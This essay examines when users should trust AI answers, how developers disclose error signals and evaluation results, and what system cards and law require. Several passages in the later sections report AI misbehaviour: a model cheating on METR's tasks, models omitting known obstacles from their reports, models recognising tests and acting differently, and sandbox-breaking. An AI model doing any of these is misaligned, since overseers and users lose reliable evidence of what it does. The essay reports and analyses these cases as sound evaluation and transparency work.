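- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

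The missing tax figure matters mainly for the first two conditions. If the developer tested the assistant on tax and it did well, tax is within its validated domain, but the user can't tell whether that happened. Silence that lowers her confidence to one third might count as evidence of recurring errors, while silence that lowers it to 76% hardly would. The rule doesn't settle where the threshold lies, but the general view doesn't need one, since she can give the answer less weight as her doubts grow.

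Suppose she is 57% confident in the answer and finds a page of official guidance that seems to support it. If she would be four times as likely to find such a page when the answer is right as when it is wrong, her confidence should rise to 84%. If the guidance counted equally strongly against the answer, her confidence should fall to 25%. A philosopher who thinks authorities replace our own reasons would agree that the silence matters, because it bears on whether the assistant is an authority on tax. That philosopher would disagree with Lange about whether the user's own reading of the guidance should count once she accepts the assistant as an authority.

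Lange concludes that few current systems easily qualify for deference, because a system must show sustained accuracy, allow continuing checks on its reliability and give users a way to tell when something has gone wrong. Mistrust can then be reasonable even if the system is accurate. This seems right for a user who relies only on the developer's reputation, but it is too strict for one who has checked a fair range of the system's answers to tax questions herself. Those checks are good evidence of accuracy even if the developer did not help her make them.

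### Doubt about the developer

Suppose the concealed test is revealed, and the assistant got 88% of tax questions right. The user has little new reason to doubt its answers, but she has good reason to doubt the developer, which hid a result that customers had an interest in seeing. If the developer had published a figure of 60% instead, she would have had strong reason to doubt the answers but none to doubt the developer's honesty.

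Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, where they list both competence and epistemically virtuous behaviour among the things trustworthy AI agents must demonstrate. Exposing a developer for withholding information doesn't change how competent its assistant is, but it does change how much users can learn about that competence from what the developer does or doesn't publish.

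What else she should doubt depends on what the developer did. If it only withheld bad results, she should treat its future silences as stronger evidence of bad results. In the earlier example, lowering the chance that it publishes a bad result from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers her confidence after silence from 33% to 30%. But she would have no new reason to doubt the scores it does publish, if they are complete and accurate.

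If the exposure suggests that the developer also makes its results look better than they are, she should give those scores less weight. Suppose she is 80% confident that the assistant is reliable, and the developer would report a good score for a reliable assistant with probability 0.9. If she thinks the developer would report a good score for an unreliable assistant with probability only 0.02, a good score raises her confidence to 99%. If she comes to think the probability for an unreliable assistant is 0.5, the same score raises her confidence only to 88%. This doubt extends to the developer's figures for law, medicine and programming, even though the concealed test concerned only tax.

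A user who stops trusting the developer may still have evidence from other sources. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and recommends outside audits and community testing as a partial remedy. The user can rely on such tests if the testers chose what to measure and what to publish. She can also keep relying on answers she has checked against official guidance. But if she trusted the assistant only because of the developer's published scores, she has lost much of her reason to trust it, even if every score was accurate.

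## Do users rely more wisely when they are told about errors?

A user would do better with a plain warning, as long as she took notice of it, than by guessing what a developer's silence means. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, argue that designers should build systems that search for defeaters and show users any they find. The system might warn that it is unreliable in the case at hand (an undercutting defeater) or show independent evidence that its output is wrong (a rebutting defeater).

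People are epistemically dependent on a system when they can't easily verify its outputs. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. An operator had forgotten to reset the range of the ship's identification system, which picked up a different aircraft at an Iranian base and labelled the approaching plane as military. A warning about the range setting would have been an undercutting defeater, giving the crew reason to distrust the label. The crew did have rebutting evidence. A log of commercial flights listed the airliner, and instruments showed that it was climbing, not descending to attack. But the log's pages scattered when the ship turned sharply, and the altitude was on a screen far from the one that tracked the plane's path.

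### Types of error and the warnings that fit them

Engineers often list the ways in which a product could fail and decide what to do about each. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply this method to the information that automated systems give their users. They distinguish five sources of error:

| Source of error | Example | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| General inaccuracy | A classifier reports a cat in a video of a dog | A map showing that it relied on pixels of grass; a separate detector that picks up barking |
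| Conditions that have changed since training | A new job scheme makes some people more employable than old data suggest | A notice that this case is unlike the training data; the skills that qualify someone for the scheme |
| Missing features | An employability score ignores skills learned outside school | Information from the person concerned |
| Bias | A hiring system rejects a woman after recommending an equally qualified man | The earlier recommendation |
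| Spurious correlations | A system predicts criminality from faces | Scientific evidence that there is no such link |

The flag in the tax case responds to general inaccuracy. Spurious correlations are the hardest to design for, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp can only suggest consulting the scientific literature before building the system.

### The Dutch tax agency

In 2013 the Dutch tax agency began using an algorithm to score benefit applications for risk of fraud. Officials made the final decision on whether to treat an applicant as suspicious, but management deliberately showed them only the algorithm's verdict, without reasons or other evidence. The algorithm wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality as potential fraudsters. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the agency's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and the affair contributed to the cabinet's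 resignation in 2021.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the system could instead have shown the officials which features weighed most heavily and how uncertain the result was. It could have warned them that fraudsters had changed their methods since the training data was collected. Records showing that an applicant had lived and paid taxes at the stated address for years would have been evidence of honesty, and applicants could have sent in documents of their own. The system could also have tested whether changing only the applicant's nationality would change the verdict.

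They call a positive result on that last test a rebutting defeater, but it seems better to call it an undercutting one. If the verdict depends on nationality, the official has a reason to distrust it but no new evidence that the applicant is honest. She should set the verdict aside and treat the application like any other, whereas the tax records would give her a reason to clear the application.

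Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that officials might weigh conflicting evidence badly, that warnings take time to consider, and that someone must decide how strong a defeater has to be before the system shows it. They do not set that threshold. The case also shows a limit of their proposal, because the agency kept requesting and using nationality data even after the authority's finding had given it a clear warning.

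### Errors in plain view

The proposal assumes that people who receive a defeater will rely on the system less. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of whether people notice errors in reasoning they can read. Each of 800 participants saw an image and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, introducing a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system with similar judgements.

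| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed the error and relied heavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | does not apply |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

The last column counts people who missed the error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. Among everyone who read flawed reasoning, those who noticed the error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it rated it at 3.12, about the same as people who read intact reasoning. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would hope for this result, since people who had a defeater trusted the system less.

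But trust correlated with agreement (0.82), and people may have reported errors because they disliked the verdict. Only 4% of readers reported an error in intact reasoning when the verdict matched the answer in the benchmark that supplied the situations, compared with 27% when it didn't match. People also trusted reasoning with an invented detail and a matching verdict more (3.02) than intact reasoning with a verdict that didn't match (1.97). Park and colleagues did not control who noticed an error, so their study can't show that noticing one caused the loss of trust.

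Participants also reported errors more often when the reasoning used words such as "perhaps" (50% of the time) than when it used words such as "definitely" (41%), although their trust hardly differed. Most people have their own views on moral questions, which at least gives them a reason to look harder at a verdict they reject. The tax user usually has no opinion about the answer before she reads it, so she lacks that reason.

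### When a system states its uncertainty

A system can also tell users directly how confident it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated accuracy on multiple-choice questions and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, against 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence).

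The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their estimates accordingly. They also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

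Participants' decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions they also had to choose an answer themselves, and they usually chose the model's. They could tell which answers to doubt, but when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result and gives a further reason for it: people can't tell right answers from wrong ones when both carry the same confidence score.

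In the tax case, the effect of a warning depends heavily on what the user does next. Suppose she must answer all 1,000 questions, and she replaces the 150 flagged answers with her own. If she looks them up and gets 90% right, her total number of correct answers rises from 900 to 965. If she guesses and gets 30% right, it falls to 875. An undercutting defeater helps her only if she can suspend judgement or consult a better source.

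People may not use better sources even when they are available. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a GPT-4o model, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. Some saw no measure of uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on uncertain words.

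None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often, both when it was right (89% against 83% with no display) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). People who saw scores for each step checked less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these scores may have been clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside help. But accuracy did not improve significantly, so the scores look like a poor substitute for checking.

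The researchers chose not to select answers with good uncertainty scores, because current models are often confident when they are wrong. The experiment therefore fairly tests displays that a developer could easily add today, but not a flag as informative as the one in the tax case. Showing sources may help more. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

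### Pharmacists and dermatologists

Professionals can rely on their own knowledge. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 licensed pharmacists to check whether photographs of pills matched the prescribed drug. Each pharmacist made 100 decisions without AI and 100 with it. Half of the pharmacists, chosen at random, saw only the AI's advice, while the other half also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes.

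Without AI, pharmacists accepted 94.6% of the right drugs and rejected 81.2% of the wrong ones. With it, they made the correct decision at these rates:

| Drug | AI's advice | Decisions per group | Advice only | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | 900 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject | 240 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong | Reject | 330 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% |

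Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a wrong drug. They base this on 25 correct decisions out of 30, compared with 23. Across all the trials, the group that saw the uncertainty caught about 16 more wrong drugs but rejected about 34 more right ones, so it was slightly less accurate (93.1% compared with 94.2%). This may still be worthwhile, because giving a patient the wrong drug is much worse than checking a bottle twice.

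Showing uncertainty looks less helpful when errors are rare. Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%, or 15 prescriptions in 1,000. If the AI's advice were always correct and the rates in the table held, showing uncertainty would help pharmacists catch less than one extra wrong drug per 1,000 prescriptions and lead them to reject about 50 more correct ones. Pharmacists would probably learn to reject fewer, but they might also learn to ignore the chart.

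*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that cites medical sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology first answered questions alone. They then saw the system's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answers afterward. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

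Physicians were more cautious about the system's answer when no citation seemed to support it. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. The same caution also made them miss correct answers. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer in only 17 of 50 cases without apparent support, compared with 93 of 121 with it.

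These figures imply 75 cases in which no citation seemed supportive and either the physician or the system was right, but not both. The system was right in 50 of them. Unsupported answers were less reliable than supported ones, but in these disagreements they were still right more often than the physicians' own answers. The cases are few, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

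### Uninformed, informed and misinformed deference

Two people can accept the same answer for very different reasons. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, distinguish three kinds of deference to AI:

- **Uninformed deference:** the user accepts an answer because that is the easiest thing to do.
- **Informed deference:** she accepts it because the system gives her reliable signals that she can interpret, and they support relying on it.
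- **Misinformed deference:** she attends to signals of reliability, but they are misleading and make unwarranted deference seem justified.

If a user accepts an assistant's tax answers to save herself the trouble of checking, her deference is uninformed, even if she has seen the assistant's good record, because she doesn't base her belief on that record. If she believes an answer because a well-tested detector has not flagged it, her deference is informed. If the developer had trained the detector on mathematics and never tested it on tax, the lack of a flag might not be evidence that the answer is right, and her deference would be misinformed. The physicians who gave up a right answer because a citation seemed to support a wrong one were in a similar position.

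Karnatak and colleagues consider misinformed deference especially damaging because paying attention doesn't protect the user. An evidentialist can agree and still say that a misinformed user is often justified. If she has good reason to trust the detector, her evidence supports the answer better than it would without the detector. A bad warning system can therefore leave her beliefs well justified but more often false, since she may stop making the checks that used to catch errors.

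### False alarms and excessive distrust

If warnings are too frequent, people may conclude that the system is useless. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a research assistant with more than 2,200 professional users. When it had only about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time, and users took this as a sign that it couldn't do much. After the collection grew to over 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could see a refusal as a judgement about the evidence. The early users' conclusion was reasonable, because the small collection did limit the system. Karnatak and colleagues also recommend that a warning tell users what to do next, such as where to verify a claim.

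Some professionals distrust AI too much even when nobody has warned them about errors. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists whose own answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct advice in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. More warnings would do little for such professionals. They might benefit more from what Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call confirmers, messages that the system has looked for problems and found none. Telling the tax user that 98% of unflagged answers are right would have this effect.

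A warning can also be too weak to defeat a belief and still be worth acting on. In the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model, an alert raised the chance that a patient had sepsis only from about 7% to 12%. A nurse who saw an alert could still reasonably believe that the patient probably didn't have sepsis, but she might have good reason to check because a missed case can do serious harm.

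### When ignoring a warning costs a user her justification

The tax flag is a much stronger warning, because it lowers the chance that an answer is right from 90% to 47%. Suppose the developer starts displaying the flags and explains what they mean. A careless user reads the explanation and sees the flags, but still believes every answer. Of her 1,000 beliefs, 100 are still false. But her evidence no longer supports the 150 flagged answers well enough to justify believing them, even the 70 that are true. An evidentialist would have counted all 1,000 beliefs as justified before the flags appeared, so disclosure has left her with fewer justified beliefs. Reliabilists can agree if they treat ignoring a visible flag as a separate, less reliable method than simply trusting the assistant about tax.

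The user loses her justification in this way only if she receives the warning and understands it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp hold that someone violates the norms of good reasoning by wilfully ignoring a defeater, but not by being unaware of it. If the tax user already knew that one answer in ten is wrong, a general notice that AI can make mistakes would not change her justification.

A user can also have a good reason to set a warning aside, such as having checked the answer against official guidance. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is not enough. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Karnatak and colleagues discuss, two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned whether the decisions existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. The court sanctioned both lawyers, partly because they kept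 defending the citations after the court and the opposing side had raised doubts. Those doubts gave the lawyers a reason to distrust what ChatGPT said about the decisions. Further assurance from ChatGPT could not remove that reason, but checking a legal database could have settled whether the decisions existed.

The careless user's loss of justification is a poor reason to hide the flags. If they were hidden, her beliefs would stay justified only because she wouldn't know which ones to doubt, and she would still hold the same 100 false beliefs. If they are shown, she can avoid 80 of those errors by paying attention.

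## What should evaluation reports disclose about error signals?

A developer that chooses to disclose its flags still has to decide what to publish about them. A statement in a system card that an internal signal predicts errors wouldn't help the tax user much, because she wants to know whether to believe the answer in front of her. A useful report would include facts that help her decide.

### What the user needs to know

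A user needs to know whether an error signal exists and how hard the developer looked for one. A developer's statement that it found no signal is weak evidence that none exists if nobody trained a probe. Looking can take little data and compute where the right answers are known. Yuan and colleagues needed only 20 mathematics problems to train a probe with an AUROC of 0.956, and using it took one pass through the model. But the developer would have to test such a probe on tax questions before drawing any conclusions about errors on them.

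She also needs to know which version of the assistant the figures describe. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated version made more factual errors than the first on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Figures for the first version were therefore out of date after three weeks.

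Reports should also disclose the settings used for each test. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that covers most use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but someone using the lowest setting shouldn't expect the accuracy that OpenAI measured at the highest.

If there is a signal, she needs to know how often it fires, how many errors it catches and how many right answers it flags. She also needs the assistant's accuracy with and without it. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s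 GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of attempts with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. A reader who saw only the last one would not have known that it depended on counting cheating as success.

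The user then needs to know what the product does with the signal. An assistant might withhold flagged answers, display the flags or only log them, and how much she should trust the answers she sees depends on which it does. When Claude Fable 5 first came out, classifiers screened each question for sensitive subjects, and in Anthropic's own apps a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event. Someone who looked only at the answers could therefore have attributed Opus's mistakes to Fable.

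Finally, she needs to know which results the developer withheld and why, since the reason affects how much the omission should worry her. She also needs to know what would make the developer change its assessment. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. A developer can also say in advance what would change its assessment. For example, it could promise to withdraw its 90% figure for tax if monthly checks of real answers gave a figure below 85%.

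The table compares these needs with existing standards. A "no" in the last column means that the only support for the item is the argument about what a user needs.

| What to disclose | Does an existing standard ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Error signals looked for, and what the developer found | No |
| Model version, settings and tasks | Yes; the Foundation Model Transparency Index and *Evaluation Cards* cover most of this |
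| How often the signal fires, errors caught and right answers flagged | No |
| Accuracy with and without the signal | In part; the index asks how well safeguards added after training work |
| Whether the product uses or shows the signal | No, though the index asks about safeguards in products |
| Results withheld, and why | In part; *Evaluation Cards* asks about unreported tests, and California law about redactions |
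| What would change the assessment | In part; assurance cases record open doubts, and the index asks for risk thresholds |

### Why AUROC is not enough

Researchers usually sum up a detector with its AUROC. For a detector that either flags an answer or doesn't, this is easy to calculate. If it catches a share *h* of the errors and flags a share *f* of the right answers, then

AUROC = (h + 1 − f) / 2.

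The tax detector catches 80% of the assistant's errors and flags 7.8% of its right answers, so its AUROC is (0.80 + 0.922) / 2, or about 0.86. The chance that a flagged answer is wrong also depends heavily on how often the assistant makes errors, which the AUROC formula doesn't include.

When 10% of answers are wrong, the share of flags that are correct is

(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.078 × 0.90) = 0.080 / 0.150 ≈ 53%.

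Now suppose that the developer improves the assistant until only 2% of its answers are wrong, and that the detector works as well as before. The share becomes

(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.078 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.092 ≈ 17%.

In 1,000 answers, the detector now catches 16 errors and mistakenly flags about 76 right answers, because there are far fewer errors to find but almost as many right answers to flag.

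A flag from the old assistant was a good reason to suspend judgement, but the new assistant's flagged answers are still right 83% of the time. That is well below its overall accuracy of 98%, so the user has a reason to check a flagged answer before claiming a large deduction, but she might still be justified in believing it when little is at stake.

AUROC also hides differences between detectors. All three of these have an AUROC of 0.86:

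| Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Flags correct when 10% of answers are wrong | Flags correct when 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.8% | 32% | 8% |
| 80% | 7.8% | 53% | 17% |
| 73% | 0.8% | 91% | 65% |

The first would suit someone who can check answers quickly and must not miss an error, and the last someone who wants to be interrupted only when something is probably wrong. Neither of them could choose from a report that gave only the AUROC.

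Research results can also make a detector look more useful than it would be in a product that makes few errors. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested got 24% to 67% of mathematics problems wrong. At those error rates, 76% to 95% of the tax detector's flags would be correct. Yuan and colleagues give AUROCs for their probes, but they don't report in the main text what share of correct solutions the probes flag at any cutoff, so a developer couldn't use that text to work out how many false alarms its customers would see.

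An evaluation report should therefore give *h*, *f* and the error rate on questions like the users' own. It would be even more helpful to state directly how often flagged and unflagged answers are right, for instance 47% and 98% of the time.

### What recent system cards report

The largest developers publish a great deal, but much of it is about misconduct and dangerous abilities. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on hallucinations is about one page long, starting on page 19, and its only subsection covers cases that users had flagged. The section on monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching a model work, runs from page 43 to page 70. These priorities make sense if the main worry is an AI agent that sabotages its monitors, but they give the tax user little information about hallucinations.

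OpenAI has published clearer figures on factual errors in the past. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5 in 2025, gives the share of claims that were wrong in answers to real ChatGPT traffic:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
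| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The second column is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a whole answer. She can't learn from either column which answers to doubt, or whether answers about tax are better or worse than average. For the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI showed the rise in factual errors only in a chart, without figures in the text, according to Infobae. It did give exact scores for HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions. The overall score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and the score on harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that make an update look worse than its predecessor. With figures for the factual errors, users could also have judged whether the rise was large enough to matter.

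Some recent disclosures concern error signals. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A programmer who asks an agent to fix a fault usually relies on the agent's account of what went wrong, so she loses a warning whenever the agent leaves out a problem it ran into. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log and a separate page on "blocker deception".

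Anthropic sometimes identifies a particular task on which users should be careful. Its card for Mythos 5.2 describes a trial with teams of biologists and other specialists. Passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describe the model as very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. Scientists can use this information, but the statement in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that hallucination has "markedly improved" is much harder to act on unless they know how often the previous model hallucinated.

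In the same card, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal representations apparently distinguish tests from real use in most cases, although it has seen only modest effects on behaviour. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results will be a poor guide to its ordinary answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by measuring errors in real traffic, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

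Google's introspection probes show that a developer can run probes on a live product. A developer could go further by telling users what such probes reveal about wrong answers.

Change logs are useful partly because cards contain mistakes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that named the wrong model. It also corrected the setting reported for Fable's best result on one test, from "max effort" to "high effort". A reader who had chosen max effort, the most expensive setting, because of that result would want to know about the correction.

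### Indexes and reporting standards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 kinds of information they could publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the fall should be interpreted with care because the researchers changed the criteria and added companies. The scores also describe models that the companies have since replaced, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

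Several of the index's questions match the list above. They cover whether a company publishes its test results, lets outsiders reproduce them, names its outside evaluators, measures how well its safeguards work, keeps a change log, and has checked how far its training data overlaps with its tests. If a model has seen the test questions in training, its score will overstate how well it does on new ones. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap. None of the 100 questions covers internal error signals, so a company could get full marks without mentioning them.

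The tool in *Evaluation Cards* collected about 102,000 individual results and checked whether each came with basic settings, such as the maximum length of an answer. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside testers had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outside testers supplied 17% on average. The tool may have missed settings that a company published elsewhere, but readers would also have had to find them.

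Results for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs came from only one party each, so readers could rarely compare a developer's figure with anyone else's. Different organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of them. A user who sees one score should therefore allow that another tester might have got a noticeably different one.

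*EvalCards* (2025), another proposal with similar aims, reviews research on the shortcomings of evaluation reports and how those shortcomings harm people who rely on the reports. If such standards added a few fields for error signals, developers could report how often those signals occur alongside the score.

### Assurance cases

Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices often have to write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system will work as intended in a particular setting. It breaks a general claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues explain in *CoDefeater* (2024) that engineers also record defeaters, or doubts about the claims. For the claim that a drone has enough charge to complete its mission, their example of a defeater is "unless the battery monitor is not calibrated". Pollock would call this an undercutting defeater, since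 a faulty monitor gives us no reason to think the battery is low.

Recording doubts helps because people who set out only to prove that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. The assurance case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams includes 61 claims and 103 recorded doubts, called defeaters.

An AI developer could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it claims that at least 97% of unflagged answers to small-business tax questions are right. Its record might look like this:

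| Defeater | Status |
|---|---|
| Unless the developer tested the detector on an older version | Resolved: it repeated the test on the current version |
| Unless real questions are harder than the test questions | Open: few test questions concerned exemptions |
| Unless the model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Partly resolved: a check of 200 real answers gave a similar figure |
| Unless tax rates have changed since training | Open each April until the developer repeats the test |

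The user could act on the second and fourth rows immediately by checking answers about exemptions and any that depend on this year's rates. She can also see from the record what would change the developer's assessment.

Such a record contains only the doubts that someone thought of. When Gohar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to find the defeaters in two assurance cases, it fully identified more than half of those the human analysts had listed and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five plausible new ones for the drone, including the need to dodge repeated interference such as bird attacks. The defeaters it missed tended to be doubts about unstated assumptions. Newer models would probably do better, but people also overlook unstated assumptions. For an AI system, one crucial assumption is that users will ask the sort of questions the developer tested.

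### What the law requires

No major law yet requires developers to tell ordinary users about internal error signals, though several require similar disclosures for particular products or risks.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Providers must tell the organisations that deploy these systems what accuracy to expect, how it was measured and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect it. A topic on which the system is known to fail often would seem to be such a circumstance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. A general assistant that answers tax questions is unlikely to be classed as high-risk.

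Developers of general-purpose models must instead keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories with the most capable models agree to send the AI Office reports on severe risks and to publish summaries where necessary. Most of this information never reaches the people who ask the models questions. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, mainly because they published more about matters such as usage policies.

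California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not cover errors such as wrong answers about tax, but its rule on redaction would suit any evaluation report. A developer may remove trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so that someone can later check whether the justification was honest.

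American rules on clinical software come closest to requiring the disclosures listed above. A federal rule, HTI-1, requires developers of certified health records software to provide plain-language information about the predictive tools they supply, including intended uses, uses to avoid, performance in testing and, if available, performance on outside data. Such a rule would have helped hospitals that were considering Epic's sepsis model. But developers have to give access to this information only to a limited set of users, which need not include every nurse who sees an alert. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping these requirements. A separate law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

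Consumer law concerns what a company led people to believe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A developer might violate this standard if it advertised 90% accuracy on tax questions while concealing a topic on which most answers were wrong. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The same month, according to CBS News, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The suits concern harm to users, especially children, rather than ordinary factual errors. If they succeed, though, developers will have more reason to make sure their public claims match their private evidence.

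### Security and trade secrets

Developers may object that publishing error signals would help attackers. Someone who knew exactly how a detector worked could look for wrong or dangerous outputs that it doesn't flag. This is a good reason to keep the probe's weights and the most sensitive test questions private, but the user needs only the detector's error rates. Anthropic similarly told readers that Sonnet 5's activations distinguish tests from real use without explaining how to read those activations. Error rates for tax questions carry little risk, but they can be sensitive when the detector looks for something like help with weapons, since they reveal how often an attack would get through.

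Trade secrets raise a similar issue. A rival could learn from how a developer built its detector, and perhaps a little from knowing which topics it handles poorly. But a poor result on tax questions is mainly embarrassing, and if embarrassment justified secrecy, developers would publish only good results. They could publish the result without the method and state which details they removed, as California already requires for reports on catastrophic risk.

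### Training against the signal

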